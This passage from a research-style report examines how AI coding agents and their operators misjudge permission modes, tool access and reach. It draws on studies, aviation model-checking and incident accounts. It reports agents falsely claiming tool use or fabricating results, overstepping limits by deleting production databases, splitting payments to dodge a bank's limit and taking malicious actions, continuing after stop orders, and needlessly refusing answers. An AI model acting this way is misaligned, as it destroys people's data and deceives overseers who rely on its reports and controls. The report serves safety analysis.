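| Version of the model | False tool use, no-tool task | False tool use, distractor task | Score on ordinary tool tasks |
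|---|---|---|---|
| Before the training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained without a reasoning step | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained with a reasoning step | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

Yin and colleagues conclude that the reasoning step is the factor most closely associated with the increase. That seems plausible, but the version that reasoned also learned far more about using tools, as its score shows, and some of its false claims may come from that instead. In a separate experiment that avoids this problem, the researchers trained the same model to solve math problems step by step, with no tools involved, and its false tool use also rose.

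Each rate is the share of responses that a judge model flagged as false tool use. People screened the requests beforehand to exclude any that a model could partly answer from memory. A judge model can process thousands of responses cheaply, but it has to interpret text. If a model with no tools writes out what a call would look like, the judge must decide whether this is an illustration or a false claim.

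Results for a 7-billion-parameter model from 2024 are weak evidence about the large models that people now use as agents. Even among small models, the rates vary widely. Qwen3-8B, a newer model of similar size, made false claims in only 4.1 percent of the no-tool tests with reasoning off and 5.4 percent with it on. In the distractor task, those rates rose to 36.2 and 56.8 percent. The no-tool test is also unusual because the instructions don't mention tools, so the model has to detect their absence on its own.

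Vendors can also train against false claims, although this may make the model worse at ordinary tool tasks. Telling the trained Qwen2.5 model not to use tools it didn't have only lowered its rate of false claims in the no-tool task from 90.2 to 87.5 percent. Further training on examples of honest and dishonest answers lowered the rate to 55.8 percent, but the model's score on ordinary tool tasks fell from 0.45 to 0.34.

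OpenAI now tests its leading models for the same kind of failure. One test gives the model a task that would normally require a web search, but without the search tool, and checks whether its final message discloses that the tool was unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol's final messages omitted this ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra's. In another test, which uses coding tasks chosen to elicit dishonesty, Sol's final reports were misleading four times as often as Astra's. Misleading reports include false claims about which tools the model had and which actions it had completed.

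The problem persisted for more than a year after o3, and then one vendor greatly reduced it between two models. Astra also reasons before it acts, which suggests that reasoning doesn't make false claims of tool use unavoidable. OpenAI ran both tests without the instructions its own products normally include to discourage such claims, so users of those products may see fewer of them. Developers who build other harnesses around the same model may not include similar instructions.

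### Tools that fail without an error message

In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) studied what a model tells the user when a tool runs but returns nothing useful. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's smaller models, for facts it could get only by calling a tool, such as a bank balance. Every call returned an unusable result.

The researchers counted a response as dishonest if the model presented a value that the tool's result didn't support, or gave a false reason for declining. For example, if the tool returned the garbled balance `#Zx!!`, the model might invent a figure, repeat the garbled text as the balance, or claim that it couldn't look up balances.

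When told to base its answers on the tool's output, the model was dishonest in 14.1 percent of 688 tests. The rate depended heavily on how the tool failed. The model never responded dishonestly when the result was marked as an error, but it did so 45.3 percent of the time when the result was marked "ok" and the value was blacked out. The rate was 23.3 percent for garbled values and 3.5 percent for results that broke off before the value.

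The overall rate is an average over eight kinds of failure, tested in equal numbers, and only two of them came with an error message, so it doesn't estimate how often agents fabricate in practice. The difference between failures with and without an error message is much more informative. This model reported problems honestly when the harness returned an error message, but often failed to infer them without one.

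But the model could recognize most of the failures. When Sethi and colleagues required it to write "OK" or "FAILED" before each answer, dishonest responses fell to 0.87 percent. The study is somewhat weakened by its use of a larger model from the same family as the judge, and the researchers checked that model's judgments against human labels on only 30 responses. Three other models, all small or open, showed the same general pattern.

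False claims of inability were rare, at no more than 1.74 percent of responses, but they are hard to score. In 336 further tests, the request went beyond what the tool could do, so a model that said so was correct. A judge that didn't know the tool's abilities would have marked these answers as false excuses. An operator has the same difficulty telling whether an agent's "I can't do that" is true.

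### How the available tools affect behavior

Giving a model a tool can also make it underestimate its own abilities. *When Tools Get in the Way* (Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026), a study by an overlapping group, tested six models on 500 easy questions, such as which planet is closest to the Sun. The models answered 98.2 percent correctly with no tool, but only 63.5 percent when they had a related tool that the question didn't require, such as one that looks up astronomical data.

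Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the largest drop, from 99.4 to 23.4 percent, although it called the unnecessary tool in only 7.8 percent of tests. It correctly named the instrument that measures wind speed when it had no tool, but with a weather tool available, it replied that it could only provide weather information. It seems to have treated the list of tools as a complete list of what it was allowed to do.

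Not every model made this mistake. Grok 4.1 Fast answered every question correctly with the tool available, and GPT-OSS 20B, a small open model, lost only about one percentage point. Paturi and colleagues found that adding a short statement that tools were optional and didn't limit what the model could answer restored most of the lost answers. But the statement also made some models less likely to use a tool when they needed one.

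Their experiment also included a condition in which the conversation already contained a successful use of the tool. In this condition, the models correctly answered 410 of the 1,056 questions that they had started getting wrong when the tool became available. But they got 232 other questions wrong that they had answered correctly with the tool available but unused. The researchers ran each question only once per condition, so some of these changes may be random.

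Tools can also make a model do more than it should. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) gave two open models the rules of a simulated bank, which limited each transfer to $1,000 and prohibited splitting a larger payment to avoid the limit. Each model received 250 requests in each of three conditions, for a total of 1,500 runs. In one condition the model could only write text. In the other two it had a transfer tool, and the bank blocked forbidden transfers in one and let them through in the other.

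Llama 3.1 never gave advice that broke the rules when it answered in text, but with tools it made or attempted forbidden transfers in 12 to 85 percent of runs, depending on how the researchers worded the request. In one example, the model refused to move $2,000 because of the limit when it had no tools, but made two transfers of $1,000 when it had them.

The abstract states that both models complied perfectly in text, but in the results Mistral 7B gave rule-breaking advice in response to up to 18 percent of some kinds of request. The comparison is also uneven, because a model without tools can't make a forbidden transfer even if it misunderstands the rules. The tests covered only two older open models on one simulated task, so they can't show how current agents behave.

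The study still gives operators a reason not to assume that an agent will behave the same way with tools as it does in a plain chat. For example, the chat version might answer perfectly when asked whether it would respect a spending limit. That answer shows that the model can state the rule, but it is weak evidence of what the model will do with access to an account.

Models may also take working access as a sign of permission. OpenAI's card for Astra includes tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute gave the model difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulated environment. Internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. When the rules didn't mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, for example by trying to slip harmful code into an open-source project. When the rules prohibited internet access more explicitly, it did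 so in 2 of 500 runs.

The difference suggests that one missing sentence can matter a great deal. But a misunderstanding is probably only part of the explanation, because Astra often reasoned about the task's limits before exceeding them. It also often reasoned that the environment might be simulated, which was true, so AISI couldn't tell how Astra would act in a real one.

In some runs, Astra asked the user for permission, received only automated messages, and went ahead. An operator who saw the request in a log might assume that someone had approved it. In some cases, Astra went ahead even though its reasoning had identified the messages as automated.

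### Misjudging who can see a message

An agent's replies also have different effects on different surfaces. In a private terminal session, usually only the operator reads what the model writes, but in a team channel the same text is a message to everyone there.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that misjudged what it could do. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break a group of agents running on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to chat programs, email, files and a command line. One agent, Ash, used the open model Kimi K2.5. A researcher who wasn't Ash's owner asked it to keep a made-up password secret. Ash said it would "reply silently via email only", but it posted the reply in a public Discord channel, revealing that the secret existed.

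Shapira and colleagues conclude that their agents didn't reliably keep track of who could see which channel. Hiding a model's private reasoning doesn't solve this, because an agent can still reveal the same information in a file, a summary or a message sent to the wrong place.

Ash then misjudged the effect of one of its own actions. The researcher asked it to delete the email containing the secret, but it had no tool for deleting email. After discussing other options and getting her approval, it reset its email program and reported that the secret was gone. Ash's owner found the message still in the mailbox on the email provider's website. The reset had cut off Ash's access to its email but deleted nothing from the provider's servers. Replit's agent made a similar error in 2025 when it wrongly told its user that the deleted database could not be recovered.

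In another conversation, Ash announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, then replied whenever someone addressed it. It may have failed to keep its word. But on a surface where each new message prompts the model to answer, saying it has finished doesn't stop later messages from prompting it.

OpenClaw agents can edit their own instruction and memory files, and the harness sends some of these files to the model on every turn. If an agent writes down a false belief about its powers, that belief could therefore outlast the conversation that produced it.

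The study was designed to find failures, so it doesn't show how common they are. The software was also at an early stage and had many bugs. Even so, the email reset is a useful example because the owner could check the agent's report against the mailbox.

### Asking the model what mode it is in

The Cursor reports include wrong answers in both directions and a correct one from another model. No study has measured how often current agents answer this question correctly, so any judgment of how reliable their answers are has to rest mainly on how the model gets its information.

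When asked what it can do, a model answers from the same text that guides its actions. If that text is out of date, the answer will probably be wrong, and asking again adds no evidence. The answer is most trustworthy when the harness has just sent an accurate notice of the mode. It deserves more doubt after the mode has switched mid-chat, the harness has condensed a long conversation, or a task has moved to another surface.

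Some questions are harder for the model than others.

| What the operator wants to know | What the model can go on | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Which mode is active | System instructions and mode notices | They may be out of date. |
| Which tools it has | Tool definitions | The harness may still block a listed tool. |
| Whether it ran the tests | Tool results in the conversation | The model may claim a result it never got. |
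| Whether a command could affect live data | File names, settings and past results | The credentials may open more than these suggest. |
| Who can see its reply | Any description of the channel | It may not apply this when it writes. |

For some of these questions, the model can look for better evidence, such as which account a command runs under or which branch it is working on. But testing a limit by trying to cross it is a bad idea when the limit might not exist, because an agent that tries to delete a table to check its permissions may succeed.

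The answer is more useful as a sign of what the model is about to do. In the report about Ask mode, the model said that it was in Agent mode and then tried to write files, as its answer implied. Ash's promise to reply only by email shows that a model doesn't always act as its answer implies.

An operator can catch some errors by comparing the model's answer with the mode on the screen. If the two differ, at least one is wrong or out of date, and the operator has a reason to stop before giving the agent an important task. Even if they agree, both may be wrong about what the harness will enforce.

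## Finding dangerous mismatches by comparing beliefs with the real mode

Comparing an agent's answer with the mode on the screen can reveal an existing mismatch. Cockpit researchers developed a way to find possible mismatches in advance by comparing a description of the machine with a description of what its operator believes about it.

Each description consists of states and rules for moving between them, such as a rule that a certain button takes the autopilot from holding its altitude to climbing. The analyst runs both descriptions on the same events and looks for a sequence after which the machine is in one state and the operator believes it is in another. If the number of states is limited, a program can explore all of them. Computer scientists call this model checking, where "model" means a formal description, not a language model.

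### An aircraft that climbed past its altitude

In *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (2002), the computer scientist John Rushby tried the method on an error from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour simulator missions.

Air traffic control had cleared one crew to climb to 5,000 feet. The captain selected that altitude, which turned on, or armed, altitude capture, a function that would end the climb there. Shortly after the aircraft passed 4,000 feet, the autopilot switched to a mode for leveling off smoothly, and capture turned off because the new mode had taken over its job. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the rate of climb. Earlier in the climb this would have been harmless, but now it took the autopilot out of the leveling mode while capture was off, so nothing would stop the climb. "Five thousand. Oops,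 it didn't arm," the captain said as the aircraft climbed through its assigned altitude. He intervened, and the aircraft leveled off at about 5,500 feet. The only sign that capture was off had been a blank space where the display used to read "ALT".

Rushby described the autopilot with two variables, its climb mode and whether capture was on. He described the pilot's belief with only one, whether the aircraft would stop at the selected altitude. The pilot believes the limit stays in force from when they turn capture on until the aircraft reaches that altitude or they turn capture off. The program found a mismatch between this belief and the autopilot's behavior after three events.

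| Event | State of the autopilot | Will the climb stop at the selected altitude? | Does the pilot think so? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Climbing, capture off | No | No |
| The pilot turns capture on | Climbing, capture on | Yes | Yes |
| The aircraft gets close to the altitude | Leveling off, capture off | Yes | Yes |
| The pilot selects a rate of climb | Climbing, capture off | No | Yes |

The search took 0.24 seconds on an ordinary computer of the time. Nancy Leveson and a colleague had already found this flaw by hand, working from a formal description, and had proposed a repair. When Rushby added their repair to his description, the program found that the button for holding the current altitude now turned capture off without the pilot expecting it. After he fixed that, the program found that if the pilot pressed the capture button again to cancel the limit after the aircraft had begun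 leveling off, the aircraft would level off anyway. After one more change, the program checked all seven reachable states and found no disagreement.

Rushby didn't know whether his rules matched the real autopilot, so his results don't certify any aircraft. But they show that a sensible repair can easily create another mismatch, and that a program can find it with little effort.

### What counts as a disagreement

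Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann also combined a description of the machine with one of the user's understanding. According to *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions* (Bredereke and Lankenau, 2004), Degani and Heymann searched the combination for "error", "blocking" and "augmenting" states. In an error state, the user is wrong about the current mode. In a blocking state, the machine can make a mode change that the user doesn't know about, such as when Shift+Tab approves a plan in Claude Code. In an augmenting state, the user expects a mode change that the machine won't make, such as when a developer types "switch to plan mode" and expects the permission mode to change.

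Bredereke and Lankenau, computer scientists at the University of Bremen, wanted an exact definition of mode confusion. Theirs relies on a mathematical object called a failure, which is a pair (s, X). Here s is a sequence of events, and X is a set of events that the system may refuse to produce or accept after s. Let P be the behavior that the user perceives and S the behavior that the user expects. P is consistent with S if

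traces(P) ⊆ traces(S) and failures(P) ⊆ failures(S),

where the traces are all the event sequences that can occur. In other words, the machine never does anything the user has ruled out, and never withholds anything the user is counting on. Mode confusion occurs when either condition fails for behavior that matters to safety.

Suppose a developer believes Claude Code is in Manual and so expects a prompt after each attempt to edit a file. If the session is actually in Auto, the sequence "edit requested, file changed" breaks the first condition, and the missing prompt breaks the second. Someone supervising an agent may find the missing prompt harder to notice, because it is an event that didn't happen.

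Other researchers who used such tools required the two descriptions to match exactly. Bredereke and Lankenau think this is stricter than necessary, since a user can safely know less than the machine's designer. Under this definition, a developer who is aware that they don't know whether a prompt will appear isn't confused, whether or not one appears. They can check, or act as though there will be no prompt. But Bredereke and Lankenau warn that keeping several possibilities in mind can become too much for a person.

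People may discover a mismatch late because the machine's outputs can still match what they expect. In one small example, the machine has four modes but the user knows of only three. The user's belief about the mode becomes wrong at the second input, but the outputs match what the user expects until the fourth.

### Adding the language model's belief

Two of Rushby's suggestions for future work apply well to agents. One was to check a pilot's understanding of an Airbus A320 against an A340, to find what pilots would need to relearn. The same test could check a developer's understanding of an agent in the terminal against how it behaves in a code editor. The other was to include several people with different beliefs about the same situation, such as a pilot and an air traffic controller.

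For an agent, the actual mode, the operator's belief about it and the language model's belief about it each need their own set of states, because the language model also acts on its belief.

Earlier papers contain parts of this idea. *A Mental-Model Centric Landscape of Human-AI Symbiosis* (2022) distinguishes a human's model of a task, an AI's model of it, and the true task, which neither knows. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies a safety-engineering method from Leveson's field to AI and treats language-model agents as controllers whose commands can become unsafe. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) lists an AI agent's flawed picture of the process it controls as a possible cause of accidents. None of these papers applies the idea to permission modes, so the three-way comparison below is new, and its usefulness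 is untested.

A single action, such as a file edit, either takes effect without review or doesn't, and the operator and the model may each be right or wrong about that. This gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations.

| Does the action run without review? | Does the operator think so? | Does the model think so? | What can happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | All agree. The agent acts, and the operator can check afterward. |
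| No | No | No | All agree. The agent's request waits for a decision. |
| Yes | No | Yes | The agent acts before the operator has seen the change. |
| Yes | No | No | The model suggests something tentative, and it runs at once. |
| Yes | Yes | No | The agent asks needlessly or refuses, as Cursor's agent did when it believed it was in Ask mode. |
| No | Yes | Yes | The agent stops at an unexpected prompt while the operator is away. |
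| No | Yes | No | The agent asks for approval, but the operator isn't watching for a request. |
| No | No | Yes | The model may report a change as finished while it is still waiting for approval. |

Oversight fails when the operator expects to review an action but the agent runs it without review. The operator may give a vague instruction or leave the room because they plan to make the real decision when the agent asks for approval.

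This is more worrying if the model also expects a review. Suppose a developer asks what could be removed from a crowded project folder. The model requests a command that deletes every folder with "old" in its name. Both expect the developer to review the list and object to some of it before anything is deleted, so neither checks it carefully beforehand. But there is no review, and the command runs. A model that knew this might have listed the folders and asked before deleting any. It is an open question whether current models take more risks when they expect a review, but researchers could test this by changing only what the model reads about its mode.

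### Are the other mismatches harmless?

The other four mismatches in the table seem mainly to waste time or produce false reports. That is often true, but not always.

Suppose an operator finds a leaked password one evening, tells the agent to revoke it, and goes home. The operator thinks the agent can do this without approval, but the session is in Manual, so an approval prompt stays unanswered all night while the password still works. The mismatch only delays the revocation, but an attacker could use the password in the meantime.

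Blocked actions can surprise people. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026) reconstructs 30 episodes from public bug reports about three coding agents. In three of them, the software blocked an action the person had clearly authorized. Some users of OpenAI's Codex desktop app had given the agent full access and set it never to ask for approval, but the app still rejected deletions they had checked beforehand, showing only the message "blocked by policy". A hidden setting for each task had overridden the visible one. Yan chose episodes with detailed records, so these counts don't show how often such blocks happen.

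False reports can also lead to real changes. In another of Yan's episodes, Codex showed an error for a change that had succeeded, and the retry created duplicate work. If the change had been a payment, the recipient might have been paid twice.

An operator who is right about the mode can still suffer from the model's mistake. If the operator knows that deletions run immediately but the model expects a review, a command the model meant as tentative will still delete the folders. The operator has a better chance of catching this because they know they have to watch. The table therefore shows when operators rely on a check that isn't there, but it doesn't rank mismatches by damage. The other mismatches are probably mostly a nuisance for ordinary edits that a developer can undo, but they deserve equal attention when actions are urgent or irreversible.

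### Mistaking a live system for a test copy

Reach can be checked the same way, by comparing whether a command will affect live data with what the operator and the model each believe. Oversight fails when the data is live but the operator believes it is a test copy.

If only the model is mistaken, the outcome depends on whether the operator reviews the command before it runs. An operator who knows the database is live can refuse the command at a prompt, but in a mode without prompts they may not be able to stop it in time. A full search would therefore have to cover both whether the database is live and whether the mode prompts for review. Each question has three yes-or-no values (the fact, the model's belief and the operator's belief), which gives 2⁶, or 64, combinations.

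The reverse mistake can be harmful too. Suppose an operator asks for a security fix on the live server, and both the operator and the model believe the agent is working there. If the agent is really working on a test copy, it can apply the fix correctly and report success while the live server stays vulnerable.

### A search by hand

The team in this example uses Claude Code in the terminal and the VS Code panel, with standard settings and bypassPermissions unavailable. Its project file includes a request for a plan before any change. The action is an edit to an ordinary source file in the working directory, which Auto mode allows without review.

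The search requires a guess about what the operator believes. In this small example, which needs only four events, we assume the operator thinks the project file guarantees a plan before each task, wherever they work. We also assume the model correctly follows the harness's notices.

| Event | Do edits run without review? | Does the operator think so? | Does the model think so? |
|---|---|---|---|
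| Open a terminal session | No | No | No |
| Open a conversation in the VS Code panel | Yes | No | Yes |
| Approve a plan and continue in Auto | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Give the agent a new task | As before | No | As before |

A search for the shortest path to a dangerous state starts before any session is open and checks every single event, then every pair, and so on. If the operator opens a terminal session, their belief matches the real mode. The search ends after one event, because opening a conversation in the VS Code panel leads to a dangerous state in which edits run without review while the operator expects a plan.

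Now suppose every developer fixes this by setting the extension to start in plan mode. Both surfaces then start in agreement, and no pair of events causes trouble either. But there is a dangerous path of three events:

1. The developer opens a session on either surface, and it starts in plan mode.
2. They approve the plan and continue in Auto, so edits run without review, as they expect.
3. They give the agent a new task in the same session and expect a new plan, but the session is still in Auto.

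Anthropic says the developer has to switch back to plan mode or start the next prompt with `/plan` to plan again. The team's fix for VS Code was correct, but it did not close this second path, which had always existed in the terminal. A developer who has only given the agent one task per session would have no reason to know about it.

A small fault can also make the model wrong. Suppose the harness passes the model the developer's approval of the plan, but not their choice between continuing in Auto and reviewing each edit. If the model assumes that each edit will prompt for approval, then after the same three events both the operator and the model expect a review that won't happen. This fault is hypothetical, but Cursor had a similar problem with missing or outdated mode information.

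If the developer starts every new task with `/plan`, and the harness's notices are complete, the search finds no dangerous state. But people forget, which Rushby represented with a rule that could flip the pilot's belief at any moment. The program then found many disagreements between the pilot's belief and the real mode. Next he added a light that showed whether capture was on, and had the pilot check it before every action. With this light and his earlier repairs, the pilot's belief was correct after every action the pilot took.

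Reading the mode label before each task would do the same for the developer, as long as the label is right. In September 2026, users could control a Claude Code session on their computer from the phone app, but Anthropic noted that the session never reported bypassPermissions to the app. If a user switched to that mode in the terminal, the phone kept showing the earlier one. The developer would also have to check the label every time, as the imaginary pilot does with the light, and the real pilots in the eye-tracking study often failed to check their mode labels.

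### Limits of the method

The analyst has to guess what operators believe. Bredereke and Lankenau call it notoriously difficult to extract these beliefs from individuals, who learn, forget, and use only part of what they know in any one task. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) still lists this as a challenge. Rushby argues that a plausible belief, such as one taken from training materials, is enough because the analyst is looking for bad designs. That is reasonable for finding problems. If a belief that many newcomers could form leads to an unreviewed deletion in three steps, the vendor should want to know. But the search can't show how many people hold the belief or how often they would follow that path. Finding no mismatch also doesn't rule out a problem, since operators may hold some other belief that the analyst never tried.

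The yes-or-no table leaves out uncertainty. Adding "unknown" as a third option for both the operator's belief and the model's gives 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 combinations. The table also leaves out who does the review. In Auto, the classifier reviews most shell commands, so a developer who expects to approve them personally is wrong only about who reviews them. To capture that difference, an analyst can ask whether the action will run without the operator's approval.

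A language model's belief is harder to describe than a pilot's because it may not be a single state. The same model can respond differently to small changes in the text, and two models can respond differently to the same text. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) describes simulated tasks in which a summary of the conversation left out one of the operator's limits. In one task, an agent had been told to show a list of emails and wait for confirmation before deleting any. The summary left out this instruction, and the agent deleted three emails. Its permissions hadn't changed, but it no longer had any reason to expect a review. In another task, two models received the same summary, which left out an order not to suspend any accounts. Both saved a recommendation as the operator had asked, but they behaved differently in the final turn.

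So the analyst would have to describe the model's belief with a probability instead of a fixed answer. This can be easier to measure than a pilot's belief, because researchers can rerun a model from the same point in a conversation hundreds of times and count how often it acts as though a review is coming. They would need to repeat the count for each new model.

The description of the machine can also be wrong. The worked search assumes that Anthropic's documentation is accurate, but software doesn't always behave as documented. In three of Yan's 30 episodes, a control failed even though the person had understood it correctly. A search based on the documented rules would have missed these failures.

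Even a correct description can become outdated within weeks. For example, the one-event path to a dangerous state didn't exist on Enterprise plans while conversations there still started in Manual by default. A computer could repeat the search for each release, since Rushby reports that such programs routinely handle tens of millions of states. Most of the effort would go into keeping the rules up to date, which is much easier for a vendor with the source code than for a customer who has to piece the rules together from documentation.

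## Incidents in which someone was wrong about the agent's powers

Only incidents can show whether the potentially harmful mismatches found in documented rules have caused harm. When comparing incidents, it helps to ask what the agent could actually do, what the operator believed it could do, what the model appeared to believe, and whether a correct belief would have prevented the harm. The answers are often incomplete, because the people who describe an incident usually have something at stake and few record the agent's settings.

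### A token with more power than anyone expected

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations and payments. On April 24, 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database, which held its customers' live data, in about nine seconds.

The fullest account comes from the company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into mismatched credentials. It decided, without being asked to delete anything, to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It looked for an access token, which works like a password for software, found one in a file unrelated to its task, and sent Railway a single deletion request. The volume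 held production data, and the backups stored with it were also lost.

Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and did not know it could also delete a volume. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, who gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the token gave access to everything in the account, the broadest level Railway offers. Crane writes that Railway's tokens can't be limited at all, while Abdelwahab writes that narrower ones existed but Railway hadn't made the choice obvious.

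The agent seems to have been wrong about the token in a different way from Crane. When Crane asked for an explanation, it replied that it had guessed the deletion "would be scoped to staging only" and hadn't checked whether the two environments shared the volume. The reply doesn't directly address the token's powers, but if it is accurate, the agent thought the token could delete a volume, which Crane hadn't realized, and underestimated the token's reach by assuming the damage would stay within staging.

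A model's explanation after the fact is weak evidence, but the circumstances support this one. The agent was working in staging to fix a problem there, and deleting the live database would not have solved it.

The data would probably have survived if either PocketOS or the model had held a correct belief. Crane writes that PocketOS would never have stored the token if it had known what the token could do. The model would have had a good reason to leave the volume alone if it had known the volume held live data. But it might still have deleted a staging volume that nobody had asked it to touch, using a token it had found by searching unrelated files. The model's false belief explains the size of the loss better than it explains the decision to delete something.

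Less is known about the review step. Crane criticizes Railway for not asking for confirmation, but he doesn't say whether Cursor was set to ask before running commands. Jacobs writes in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, a TechSpot news story, that PocketOS was using the agent on live infrastructure instead of keeping it strictly in a test environment. This is compatible with Crane's account, because an agent with that token was not confined to staging, even when its task was there.

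A customer who deleted a volume from Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but the same deletion through the programming interface, which the agent used, took effect at once. This difference made the harm worse, but nothing in Crane's post suggests that he was counting on the 48 hours, so it wasn't what misled him. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent a Saturday helping rental companies reconstruct their bookings from payment records and emails. Railway later recovered the data from copies it held elsewhere, as Tom's Hardware also reported, and has since added the delay to the programming interface.

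A similar case followed in July. The Russian news site SecurityLab reported that Claude Opus 5 had destroyed a production database after mistaking it for a test one, and that backups restored only part of the data. The site described the case as a lesson in the consequences of unlimited access rights. By this account, the model was wrong about what it could reach, as at PocketOS, but without the operator's account we can't tell whether the operator was wrong too.

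### Amazon's Kiro

The best-known dispute over an agent's permissions concerns a December 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. The Financial Times reported it in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's summary of that story, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, change a system that customers used. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the system was down for 13 hours.

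Amazon published a rebuttal the next day, attributing the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It stressed that the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions, and that no customers contacted Amazon about it. Amazon said a misconfigured role (the set of permissions attached to an account) caused the interruption, and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with a person typing commands.

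The two accounts differ mostly about blame and are close on the agent's powers. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", and the newspaper's sources said that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the user and gave them the same permissions. Wang and colleagues describe this as the agent inheriting the engineer's elevated access. The agent also inherited the engineer's place in the approval process, so a production change that would normally have needed a second person's approval went ahead without it.

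So somebody held a false belief about reach, although Amazon's phrase leaves open whether it was the engineer or the people who manage access at AWS. It is less clear that anyone was wrong about review. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that in this outage and another one, engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention" and that the results were "entirely foreseeable". If that is right, the engineers knew they wouldn't be checking each step. (Amazon denies that the other event affected AWS.)

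Neither account includes the agent's reasoning. Kiro may have mistaken the environment for a disposable one, or it may have known that customers were using it and wrongly expected a quick rebuild.

Amazon's comparison with other tools is partly fair, because the excess permission existed before the agent used it and a careless engineer could have done the same damage. But an engineer who deletes a live environment by hand has chosen to do so. In the press account, the agent made that choice, so the engineer had no particular reason to ask beforehand whether the role allowed it. An engineer who knew what the role allowed might have narrowed it or watched the agent more closely. Amazon now requires peer review for production access, which doesn't depend on what the engineer believes.

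Both sides' evidence has weaknesses, since the newspaper's sources are anonymous and Amazon sells Kiro. Fortune (2026) describes a later episode in which an internal Amazon document cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a run of incidents, but someone removed the reference before a meeting. Amazon says that only one of those incidents involved AI and that AI didn't cause it.

Differences between Kiro's surfaces may also have played a part, though there is no direct evidence of this. Amazon stated that Kiro asks for authorization before taking any action by default. That matches the documentation for the terminal version, where Kiro asks before using any tool except the one for reading files. But it describes the editor poorly, since Kiro's *Autopilot* says the editor's default mode lets the agent change files and run commands "without asking for approval at each step". However, Kiro's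 *Privacy and security* says that Kiro needs approval before running any command the user hasn't put on a trusted list.

An engineer who had learned Kiro in the terminal could easily expect more prompts in the editor than it actually gives. But Amazon didn't say in its statement which version the engineer involved was using, and the documentation may have changed since December 2025.

### Instructions that didn't hold

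In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a production database during a freeze. The user, a company founder, had declared the freeze, repeatedly told the agent not to make any changes, and expected it to comply. The agent could still run destructive commands on the live system.

On the model's side, this looks like an ignored instruction, although the agent's confession isn't enough to establish whether it still had the freeze in its context. If it did, it already knew about the freeze, so a more accurate belief would not have helped. If it didn't, the case is closer to mode confusion.

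The founder may have made a different mistake, which was to believe that software enforced the freeze. In many companies it does, by rejecting changes until the freeze ends, but this freeze was only an instruction to the model. Wang and colleagues write that a prohibition typed into a prompt is "a request the agent weighs against others". Someone who thinks a freeze is enforced is more likely to leave valuable things within the agent's reach than someone who knows it is only an instruction. It is hard to know which the founder believed, though repeating the instruction suggests some doubt.

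Knowing the agent's real powers might not have helped the founder much, either. Wang and colleagues argue that such products let people hand over authority but give them almost no way to limit it, short of switching the agent off. The founder could have stopped using the agent or, if the product allowed it, blocked its access to the live database.

After deleting the database, the agent wrongly claimed that the data could not be recovered. If the founder had believed this and given up, the loss could have become permanent. The claim understated what the platform could do, and people are least likely to test claims of this kind.

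Crane reports that in December 2025 a Cursor agent deleted files and shut down running programs after its user had typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". The agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team admitted to a critical bug in how the software enforced Plan Mode, which is supposed to limit the agent to reading until the user approves a plan. If Crane's account is right, the user had understood both the mode and the instruction, but neither stopped the agent.

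In early 2026, a director at Meta who works on AI alignment watched an OpenClaw agent begin deleting emails in bulk from her Gmail inbox. She sent it several commands to stop, but it kept going. Wang and colleagues quote her as saying, "I couldn't stop it from my phone." She had to get to her computer to shut down the program, and by then more than 200 emails had been permanently deleted.

She had reportedly told the agent to confirm with her before acting. One explanation is that this instruction was lost from the agent's history when the harness condensed a long conversation. This is plausible, because the same thing happened in the simulated email task in *The Missing Boundary*, but Wang and colleagues' account doesn't establish that it happened here.

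How to classify the incident depends on whether the instruction was still in the model's context. If it was lost, the director believed that nothing would happen without her approval, while the model had no reason to expect a review. This is one of the eight combinations of fact and belief in which oversight fails, because deletions ran without the check she was relying on. Restoring the instruction to the context might have prevented the incident. If the instruction was still there, the model ignored it, and the case belongs with Replit's.

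The failed stop is a separate problem that did involve a difference between surfaces. The director could only send the agent messages from her phone, but she could end the process at her computer. Someone who has steered an agent from a phone for weeks could reasonably assume that "stop" would work from there. This is a mistake about the operator's powers on a surface, not the agent's. If she had known, she could have stayed near the computer while the agent worked, which would have saved some of the emails but not prevented the first deletions.

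### A folder that led somewhere else

In September 2026, Claude Code deleted 48,218 files from a developer's live project in 103 seconds. This account relies on the developer's own Reddit post, since deleted, which TechRadar reported in *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*.

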